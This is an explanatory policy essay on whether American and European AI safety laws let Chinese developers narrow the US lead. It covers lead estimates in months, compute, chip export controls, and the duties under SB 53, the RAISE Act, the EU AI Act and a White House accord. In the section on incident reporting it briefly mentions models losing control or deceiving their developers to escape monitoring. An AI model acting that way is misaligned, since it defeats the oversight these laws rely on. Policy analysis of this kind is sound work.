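# Do American and European AI safety rules hand ground to Chinese developers?

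## The claim that safety rules help Chinese developers

An AI safety mandate is a legal duty on AI developers meant to prevent severe harm. It may require them to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, report incidents, or wait a set time before deploying a new model. California, New York and the European Union have enacted some such duties. These fall mainly on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest frontier models, and their nearest foreign competitors are Chinese companies some months behind.

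Critics argue that safety mandates help China catch up because American law slows American companies while Chinese companies carry on. The argument is older than the present laws. *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay from about 2023, noted that American opponents of privacy rules and of breaking up large technology companies had already used it. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, observed that executives and lawmakers often say only that America can't lose to China, without spelling out the argument. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the British site UnHerd responded with Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

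### The steps in the argument

At full length, the claim runs like this:

1. A mandate adds cost or delay, or makes a developer withhold some capability.
2. American or European progress slows as a result.
3. Chinese developers do not slow.
4. The lead shrinks, the lead being the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American model of equal capability.
5. The smaller lead does harm.

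The steps of the argument up to and including the shrinking lead are empirical, and researchers could in principle check them. Most of the evidence is indirect, though, because no one can observe the same year both with and without a mandate.

The cost of a safety rule does not determine how much it delays a developer. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander estimated that the main American safety bills, plus the likely next round of them, would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. He subtracted 2 percent from a ten-to-one American advantage in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model), which left 9.8 to one. A reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, objects that money is the wrong measure. It argues that Facebook's legal department, about 2.5 percent of the company's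 staff, slows the company by much more than 2.5 percent. The objection is fair, but the Facebook analogy does not show how large the delay would be at an AI company.

The assumption that Chinese developers do not slow down could be wrong for two reasons. First, China has its own AI laws. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), testing rules that took effect in 2023 left some Chinese companies waiting several months for permission to launch. China's best developers still narrowed the gap, which suggests that such delays do not decide the contest. Second, Chinese developers learn from American ones. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point to OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that showed how much a model gains from working through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. If o1 had come out later, DeepSeek's model might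 have too.

Whether a smaller lead does harm is partly a question of values. Anthropic, in an essay on how the competition might stand in 2028, starts from the premise that democracies must lead in AI and authoritarian governments must not. Measurement can't settle whether that premise is right, or how much catastrophic risk a country should accept for an extra month of lead. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass harm through AI-aided cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. But the question is also partly factual, and people often skip that part. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics count too.

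Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that a lead gives the country in front some room to be careful. If the two countries are neck and neck, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep pushing, and almost nothing holds either of them back. This reason to value a lead does not depend on who deserves to win. It is a good argument, but an odd one to use against safety mandates, since a lead meant to allow caution is worth little if nobody uses it that way. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for caution. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead would allow without an agreement with China.

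*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) instead divides the argument into three premises: deregulated speed must produce a lasting lead, oversight must cause enough delay to matter, and reaching the frontier first must add more security than hasty deployment takes away. The first premise usefully adds the requirement that the lead last, which Abiri thinks is not met because Chinese models closed most of the measured gap within about a year. If leads are short, racing brings little lasting gain, but a two-month delay also uses up a larger share of any lead.

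### Safety tax and uniform mandates

The dispute concerns the competitive effect of the safety tax, or alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make a model safer. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* defines it more narrowly, as the extra cost of an aligned AI system (one that reliably does what people intend) compared with an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes the worst case, a "max tax", in which aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unsafe system and none.

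Developers pay some of this safety tax without any law. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The compliance cost of a mandate is therefore smaller than the safety tax, because it includes only what the developer would not have paid without the mandate. If a company already spends $20 million a year on testing and a new law requires it to spend $25 million, the compliance cost is $5 million a year.

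Suppose two American companies are level and a Chinese company is some way behind. Thorough testing takes a month. If only one American company tests, it falls a month behind the other and may lose customers and staff. Both therefore have a reason to skip the tests, even if both would prefer that everyone did them. A law that requires both to test removes that reason, because each loses a month and they stay level. But if the law does not apply to the Chinese company, it gains a month on both.

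Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes between getting developers to bear the tax, for instance by coordinating them, and reducing it through better techniques. A uniform mandate coordinates developers by law, which has worked in other industries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that drug makers, who compete hard to be first, rarely race to the bottom on safety because a company that cuts corners faces rejection by the regulator, enormous liability and a ruined reputation. Drug regulation also works because a foreign company that wants to sell in a country has to pass the same trials as a domestic one. An AI mandate can likewise treat foreign and domestic developers alike if it applies to every model on sale in a country. But a foreign developer can still stay out of that market, or put its model online for anyone to download.

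Amodei's proposal of September 2026 has the same boundary. Its three steps start with a single company, extend to companies in democratic countries, and end with an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. Once the democracies coordinate, no American developer loses ground to another by being careful, but all of them can still lose ground to Chinese developers. To address this, Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls, the American limits on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

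### The Chinese developers

Five Chinese companies matter most. Several publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and modify.

DeepSeek is a private company controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion with backing from the internet company Tencent. DeepSeek became famous with its R1 model in January 2025. It releases its models' weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence, but *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that its most capable future models will have to pass stricter checks before their weights are released.

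Alibaba, the publicly traded e-commerce and cloud company, has released the weights of many of its Qwen models but offers some of the strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that the company promised in July 2026 to release the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

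Moonshot AI, a private Beijing startup whose investors include Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. It published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and has since published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It makes the GLM models and has released the weights of many of them. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) places it among the developers building China's largest models.

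ByteDance, the privately held company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models. It has released the weights of some smaller models but offers its main ones through its own apps and cloud service.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The lead depends on the best model on each side, so a mandate that slows the three American companies slows the whole American frontier, whereas trouble at one Chinese company may leave another free to take its place.

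### Counting in months

The effects of a mandate are easier to compare in a single unit, months, over one period:

new lead = old lead − American slowdown + Chinese slowdown

The formula follows from the definition of a lead, which is the time between the date American developers reach a given level of capability and the later date Chinese developers reach it. Delaying the American date shortens the lead, and delaying the Chinese date lengthens it. The old lead is the one American developers would have had without the mandate.

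Suppose American developers would reach some level of capability in January and Chinese developers would reach it eight months later, in September. A mandate delays the Americans by two months, to March. The Chinese then have less to learn from, which delays them by a month, to October. The two-month American delay therefore shortens the lead by only one month, from eight months to seven.

In this example, half of the American slowdown reached China. The share of a slowdown at the leading developers that also slows those who learn from them is called the pass-through. The new lead would be six months with no pass-through and would remain eight months with complete pass-through. Chinese law or a chip shortage could slow Chinese developers further, but this calculation counts only the slowdown that the mandate causes.

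This is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever numbers go into it and cannot show that any actual mandate shortens the lead by a month, or at all. It is useful for finding what an argument leaves out. Someone who counts only the American slowdown is assuming that the Chinese slowdown is zero, and should explain why.

A 60-day wait required by statute may slow a developer by less than 60 days, since the developer can do other work in the meantime. European rules affect the lead over China only to the extent that they slow American developers, because no European company makes the leading model. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, progress could become so fast that a one-month lead would be a very large gap in capability. *Contra Scott* identifies a close race under those conditions as the case in which a mandate that actually slowed developers would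 be a disaster.

### What losing would mean

"Losing to China" can mean that a Chinese developer has the best model, and the formula measures only this. Even in this sense, comparing AI competition to a race can mislead. Arbel and Tokson argue that the competition has no finish line and that a developer who pulls ahead shows the others where to go. The main exception would be AI that improves itself so fast that no one could catch the first developer to have it, but they doubt that returns would compound that way.

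Handing ground can also mean losing market share. Market share depends on price and availability as much as on quality, so a Chinese developer can gain users without having the best model. Xinhua, a state news agency, reported in July 2026 that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the American platform for sharing AI models. That figure overstates the Chinese position, because the leading American models are not available for download and so aren't counted. The same report put Kimi K3 third in overall capability, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, at a third of the price of Anthropic's.

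Losing ground can also mean falling behind in the use of AI in industry and the military. Alexander expects China to compete hardest here, by accepting somewhat weaker models and putting them into factories, robots and drones sooner. Safety mandates on frontier developers impose no duties on factories or hospitals. Alexander contrasts them with Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which put duties on the schools, employers and hospitals that use AI to make decisions. *Contra Scott* warns against assuming that China will stay content with second place in models, since its government has a record of redirecting capital quickly once it sees an opportunity.

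A mandate's design largely determines which of these losses it risks. A rule that keeps a finished model off the market for two months immediately reduces sales and practical use, but the developer's researchers can continue with the next model. Parrack's version of pacing would instead slow research, for instance by capping the compute it uses, while letting companies keep selling and deploying the models they have.

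## How far ahead American developers are, and why

How much a safety mandate's delay matters depends on the size of American developers' lead over Chinese developers. The best estimate for the second half of 2026 is about five months, though defensible methods give anything from three to eight. The gap is smaller on everyday coding and office work, and larger on some tests that developers could not prepare for.

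### Turning a gap into months

Published estimates of the American lead nearly always measure how long ago an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. Researchers make this comparison by testing models on sets of tasks called benchmarks and combining each model's scores into one number. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the result the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level, and estimating it requires forecasting chips, talent and progress on both sides.

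Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a plain average of scores would mislead. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

chance that the model solves the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

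A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index on the same principle, which makes it possible to compare models on one scale even if they were given different tests.

Even on a good scale, a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American model's exactly, because developers release models only every few weeks or months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, scored 156.2, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, scored 158.6. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the February model and 4.4 months from the March one. K3's score is also uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 154.7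 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of roughly four to seven months even if the American scores are exactly right.

The date of the estimate matters as well. On 15 July the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose score American developers had passed seven to eight months earlier. A day later K3 cut the lag to about five months. The measured lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model arrives, then drops suddenly, so an estimate made just after a big Chinese release makes China look closer than it usually is. To smooth this out, scaling01 fitted trend lines through each country's best models and got a lag of 6.1 months, though trend lines are slow to show a real change of pace.

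The measured gap also depends on what counts as a match. When Epoch compares the two countries, it treats scores within one point as equal. By that rule, using Epoch's September 2026 scores, Kimi K2 Thinking matched OpenAI's o3 in November 2025, less than seven months after o3 came out. If a match required a higher score, Kimi K2.5 would have been the first to qualify, in January 2026, more than nine months after o3 came out.

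### What the estimates show

The longest series is Epoch's, which covers 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and measured how long ago an American model had first exceeded that model's capability. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

Measured in capability, the American lead has not shrunk nearly as much as the fall from 14 months to five suggests. The 14 months date from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, but the frontier was barely moving in 2023. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, the best American score on Epoch's index rose by less than three points. Since late 2024 it has risen by 14 points a year, or three points in about eleven weeks. K3 trailed the best American model by five points on the day of its release.

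CAISI's estimate of May 2026 put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own benchmark results had suggested two. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields, and the results show where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
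| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly kept up on the well-known public tests but fell far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not public. On CAISI's combined scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance.

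One can reasonably object to these private tests because CAISI built PortBench itself and had not published a full description of it, so DeepSeek could not check the result. CAISI also belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. Its weighting affects the result too. Each field counts equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so the three of the nine tests on which DeepSeek did worst carry half the weight. In CAISI's defence, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. Epoch's separate index also supports CAISI's result, placing V4 Pro between two American models that were 8.5 and 10.5 months old at the time.

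So eight months is probably a fair estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, but it is too long for China as a whole. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher on the same index and trailed by only five to six and a half months. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but a model it had not evaluated could be more capable.

Epoch also found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This is nearly a comparison of Chinese and American models, since most leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed. But Epoch used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of repeated random samples of the benchmark data. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. Epoch adds that open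 models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones, so its figure may understate the gap.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a much smaller number. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The figure comes from a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, about 40 more than ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0. The percentage means little because the rating's zero point is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 to every score would change the percentage without changing how often people prefer each model. On the usual version of this scale, a 40-point difference means that people prefer the American model about 56 percent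 of the time. Most people's questions don't need the best model in the world, so American models could still be several months ahead on hard tasks. The leaderboard also doesn't show steady Chinese gains, since DeepSeek's R1 trailed by only 0.4 percent in February 2025.

How far Kimi K3 trails American models depends heavily on the test. scaling01 put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is good at, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis score. On Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. The list contained no tests of cyberattack, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven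 months old.

Chinese models have tended to lag further behind in hacking than in mathematics. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93 percent on one mathematics contest, against 92 for GPT-5, but solved 40 percent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, against 74 for GPT-5. A week after K3's release, the British and American government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a complete working attack. A lead in hacking matters more to a debate about catastrophic risk than a lead in office work.

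Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 44 for K3, and ranked fourth overall (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). On a test of long coding jobs, it scored 67 percent, against 64 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a scientific version of that test, it scored 38 percent, against 68 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Moonshot's own figures.

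The size of K3.1 Pro's remaining gap is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives its Artificial Analysis score as 46 or 47, which is 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. That score conflicts with Franzen's 55, so the reported gap also calls for some caution. For scale, Franzen's figures show Moonshot gaining 11 points in the 14 weeks between K3 and K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American model on a new measure called the Progress Index. The article does not name that model, and it matters a great deal whether it was the best available or a cheaper one. The 93 days make a three-month lead plausible, but alone they are weak evidence that the broad lead is now that short.

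### Models that developers have not released

These estimates compare models that the public can use. What each side has actually built may differ, because developers sometimes hold a finished model back for safety testing, for commercial reasons or to keep rivals from learning about it. The relation is simple:

true lead = public lead + American holding time − Chinese holding time

If American developers hold a model for three months before release and Chinese developers hold theirs for one, a five-month lead in public releases means the Americans are actually seven months ahead.

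Anthropic launched Mythos Preview under a restricted programme in April 2026, but scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to a version from 24 February. If that version was as good as the one launched in April, American developers had passed K3's level by late February at the latest, which rules out the shortest estimates of K3's lag on Epoch's index. The projected lag behind Mythos Preview is longer still. In July, before K3.1 Pro came out, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch, with a range of nine to 14 months.

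Nobody outside the companies knows how long they hold finished models before release, and Chinese developers have unreleased models too. But scaling01 thinks that American companies test more thoroughly for safety, and that this alone could make their actual lead about a month longer than it appears from public releases. If so, the public lead already reflects the delay from that testing, and a mandate requiring the testing they do now would not shorten the lead further.

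### Compute, capital and talent

The lead has several causes, and training compute is the easiest to measure. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, about 16 times the 4.2 × 10²⁴ that Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later. The ratio is about 33 to 1 for xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, two of the larger training runs of 2025. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max as speculative, so only the rough size of these ratios is reliable. Alexander's figure of a ten-to-one American advantage is similar in scale.

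More compute lets a developer train larger models, run more experiments to test new ideas, and run more copies of a finished model for customers. A country with less compute can therefore build a model that matches a rival's benchmark score but be unable to run as many copies, or run them as fast.

However, a big advantage in compute does not produce an equally big lead. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 120 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, yet it came out four months earlier and scored less than one point higher. xAI may have used its compute badly, but the comparison fits a general pattern in which followers need less compute than leaders because the leaders have already run the experiments that failed.

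American developers also have much more capital. Private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese total, according to Stanford figures in Caixin Global, so Chinese private investment was about $12.4 billion. The ratio probably overstates the gap, because large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for AI out of their own revenue, and Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in the field between 2000 and 2023. The ratio may also be going out of date. In October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, about as much as all Chinese private AI investment in 2025.

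The same report counts 5,427 AI data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The count does not measure how powerful each centre is, but like the investment figures, it suggests an American lead.

Talent is the weakest part of the American advantage. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the latest year alone. China's share of the 100 most cited AI papers rose from 33 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2024. The effect on the American lead will come slowly, because a drop in arrivals does not remove the people already in America. It would be hard to reverse, and it has nothing to do with safety mandates.

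### Current chip export controls

The export controls on advanced chips began in 2022, but for most of the time since, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's processors could still rent them in other countries. The news site The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The New York Times has reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

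A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre that offers "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customers are foreign subsidiaries of such companies.

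KIberblick puts the threshold at the power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 750 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed, they would take more than five months to match the compute behind Kimi K2 Thinking and about seven years to match Epoch's figure for GPT-5. A data centre below the threshold can still run experiments and serve customers, but is far too small to train a frontier model in a useful time.

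The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government thinks buyers there may divert them. Customers with American parent companies are exempt if the seller reports the deal. The rule restores earlier licence requirements for China and several other groups of countries. Sellers can still export chips to China with a licence, so China's supply of American chips depends on how many licences the Commerce Department grants.

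Decisions about selling chips to China could easily matter more than any safety mandate. Alexander estimates that safety bills would reduce a ten-to-one American advantage in compute only to 9.8 to 1. If a tenth of the American compute went to China instead, the ratio would fall to 9 to 2, or 4.5 to 1. A politician who opposes testing requirements for fear of China, but supports selling it large numbers of the best chips, is mistaken about which policy would reduce the American lead more.

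The first reports suggest that the November rule may slow Chinese developers considerably. Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but a person familiar with the matter said the new limits could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is equally pessimistic about Chinese developers' position.

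These reports rely on anonymous insiders, and most of the delay they describe is a forecast. The rule also can't have caused all of Z.ai's delay, since one of the same insiders attributed part of it to American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The 12-month figure for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of foreign compute, which is more than the rule requires. Still, if every leading Chinese developer lost six months, the American lead would grow by three times as much as a two-month American delay would shrink it.

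### Whether the controls have worked

One argument against the chip controls is that they have not widened the American lead, if that was their purpose. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4 and about five months to match the American models of early 2026, and the controls were in force the whole time.

Another argument is that Chinese developers learned to build more efficient models because compute was scarce. Kimi K2 Thinking's result with so little training compute fits this, as does DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI found cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks than an American model of similar ability. Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If the controls led to these efficiency gains, they may have made Chinese companies stronger competitors.

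The efficiency is real, but it is much less clear that the chip controls caused it. Chinese AI companies have had far less money than American ones, which would give them a reason to economise even without the controls. Some of the savings also came from American models. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut the controls, because it lets Chinese developers build on abilities that their rivals paid to create. American developers can also learn from Chinese companies that publish their weights and methods, and can apply what they learn with many times the compute.

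The narrowing of the gap has a similar weakness as evidence, because the gap might well have been smaller without the controls. The controls also left a large loophole, if rented Nvidia chips were as important to Kimi K3 as The Information reports. The record up to 2026 therefore shows that leaky controls did not stop China from catching up, but it provides little evidence about what tight controls would do.

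The November rule is a better test. If GLM-5.5 slips well into 2027 and Kimi K4 does not appear until the middle of that year, a shortage of compute was holding Chinese developers back all along. But defences against distillation tightened at about the same time, so it will be hard to say how much of the delay is due to chips. If both models arrive roughly on schedule and close to the American frontier, it will be much harder to argue that chips secure the lead.

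## What American and European safety laws require and cost

American and European safety laws mostly require developers to write down their safety practices, publish them and follow them. None of the laws requires a developer to get permission or wait a set number of days before releasing a model. Complying probably costs a company that spends $10 billion a year on research well under 1 percent of that budget, or 2 to 3 percent on a pessimistic estimate. These estimates are rough, and the percentages would be much higher if measured against the cost of one cheap training run instead of a year's research.

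### Which models the laws cover

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets. Even so, the report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

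The California and New York laws both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Gluck explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The count includes operations used in later modifications. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people, or do $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

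The European Union's AI Act regulates many kinds of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European threshold by the end of 2028. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's short list of duties into detailed procedures that developers can follow to show that they comply.

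### The duties one by one

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish it and review it yearly | Same | Give it to the Commission's AI Office |
| Testing | Publish a summary of risk assessments | Same | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
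| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and an anonymous channel | No provision | No retaliation |
| Security | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | Same | Protect the model adequately |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the two American laws, a company's safety plan must describe which abilities would make a model a catastrophic risk, how the company looks for them and what it does if it finds them. The plan must also cover models that only the company's own staff use. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but California's attorney general can sue a large developer that does not follow its own plan. This gives a company some reason to promise less than it intends to do.

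Neither American law prescribes a particular test, as Gluck points out. A developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a frontier model, and it can put them in the model card it would probably publish anyway. The National Law Review notes that a substantially modified model needs a report too, so companies that frequently update their models will write many reports. Large developers also send California a quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The European rules are stricter about testing because they require it, and the code of practice calls for outside evaluators in most cases.

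Reportable incidents include losing control of a model, if that causes injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows materially greater risk. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe an incident has happened, so a company may have to report a problem before its engineers understand it. One report a year costs a large company almost nothing, but the cost would grow if incidents became common.

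SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing these risks. In a lawsuit over retaliation, the developer bears the burden of proof. The RAISE Act instead makes large developers register: they must file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the state's programme.

Security is the duty most likely to help America's lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander argues that a data centre secure enough to contain a hostile AI also keeps out Chinese spies. This argument is plausible where a law requires good security. It is less convincing for the American laws, which only require companies to describe their security practices, although having to publish a description may embarrass a company into improving them.

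For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European penalty is $600 million, 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. California's $1 million penalty is negligible for a large developer, so SB 53 depends mainly on publicity and on companies' willingness to comply.

California first considered much stricter rules in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out several of that bill's provisions, including yearly outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and penalties tied to the cost of computing. Legislators then narrowed SB 53 itself, according to a California Assembly analysis, by removing the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers and having the state's technology department recommend changes instead.

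Some of the rejected duties may return. In November 2026 Governor Newsom of California backed proposals for state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the proposals, the state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. These are only recommendations, but Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Cost estimates based on SB 53 could soon be too low for California.

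### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

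The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

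The auditors have no fixed deadline, and the accord sets no legal penalty for a company that misses a date, so an audit can delay a model only if the company chooses to wait for it. The accord could still lower the cost of complying with later laws, because a company that already pays an auditor will spend less if the law requires one.

### What developers were already doing

Compliance costs less than the list of duties suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety plans before California required them, and they routinely published test results with their new models. For these companies, SB 53 mostly adds paperwork, deadlines and legal review to work they already did voluntarily.

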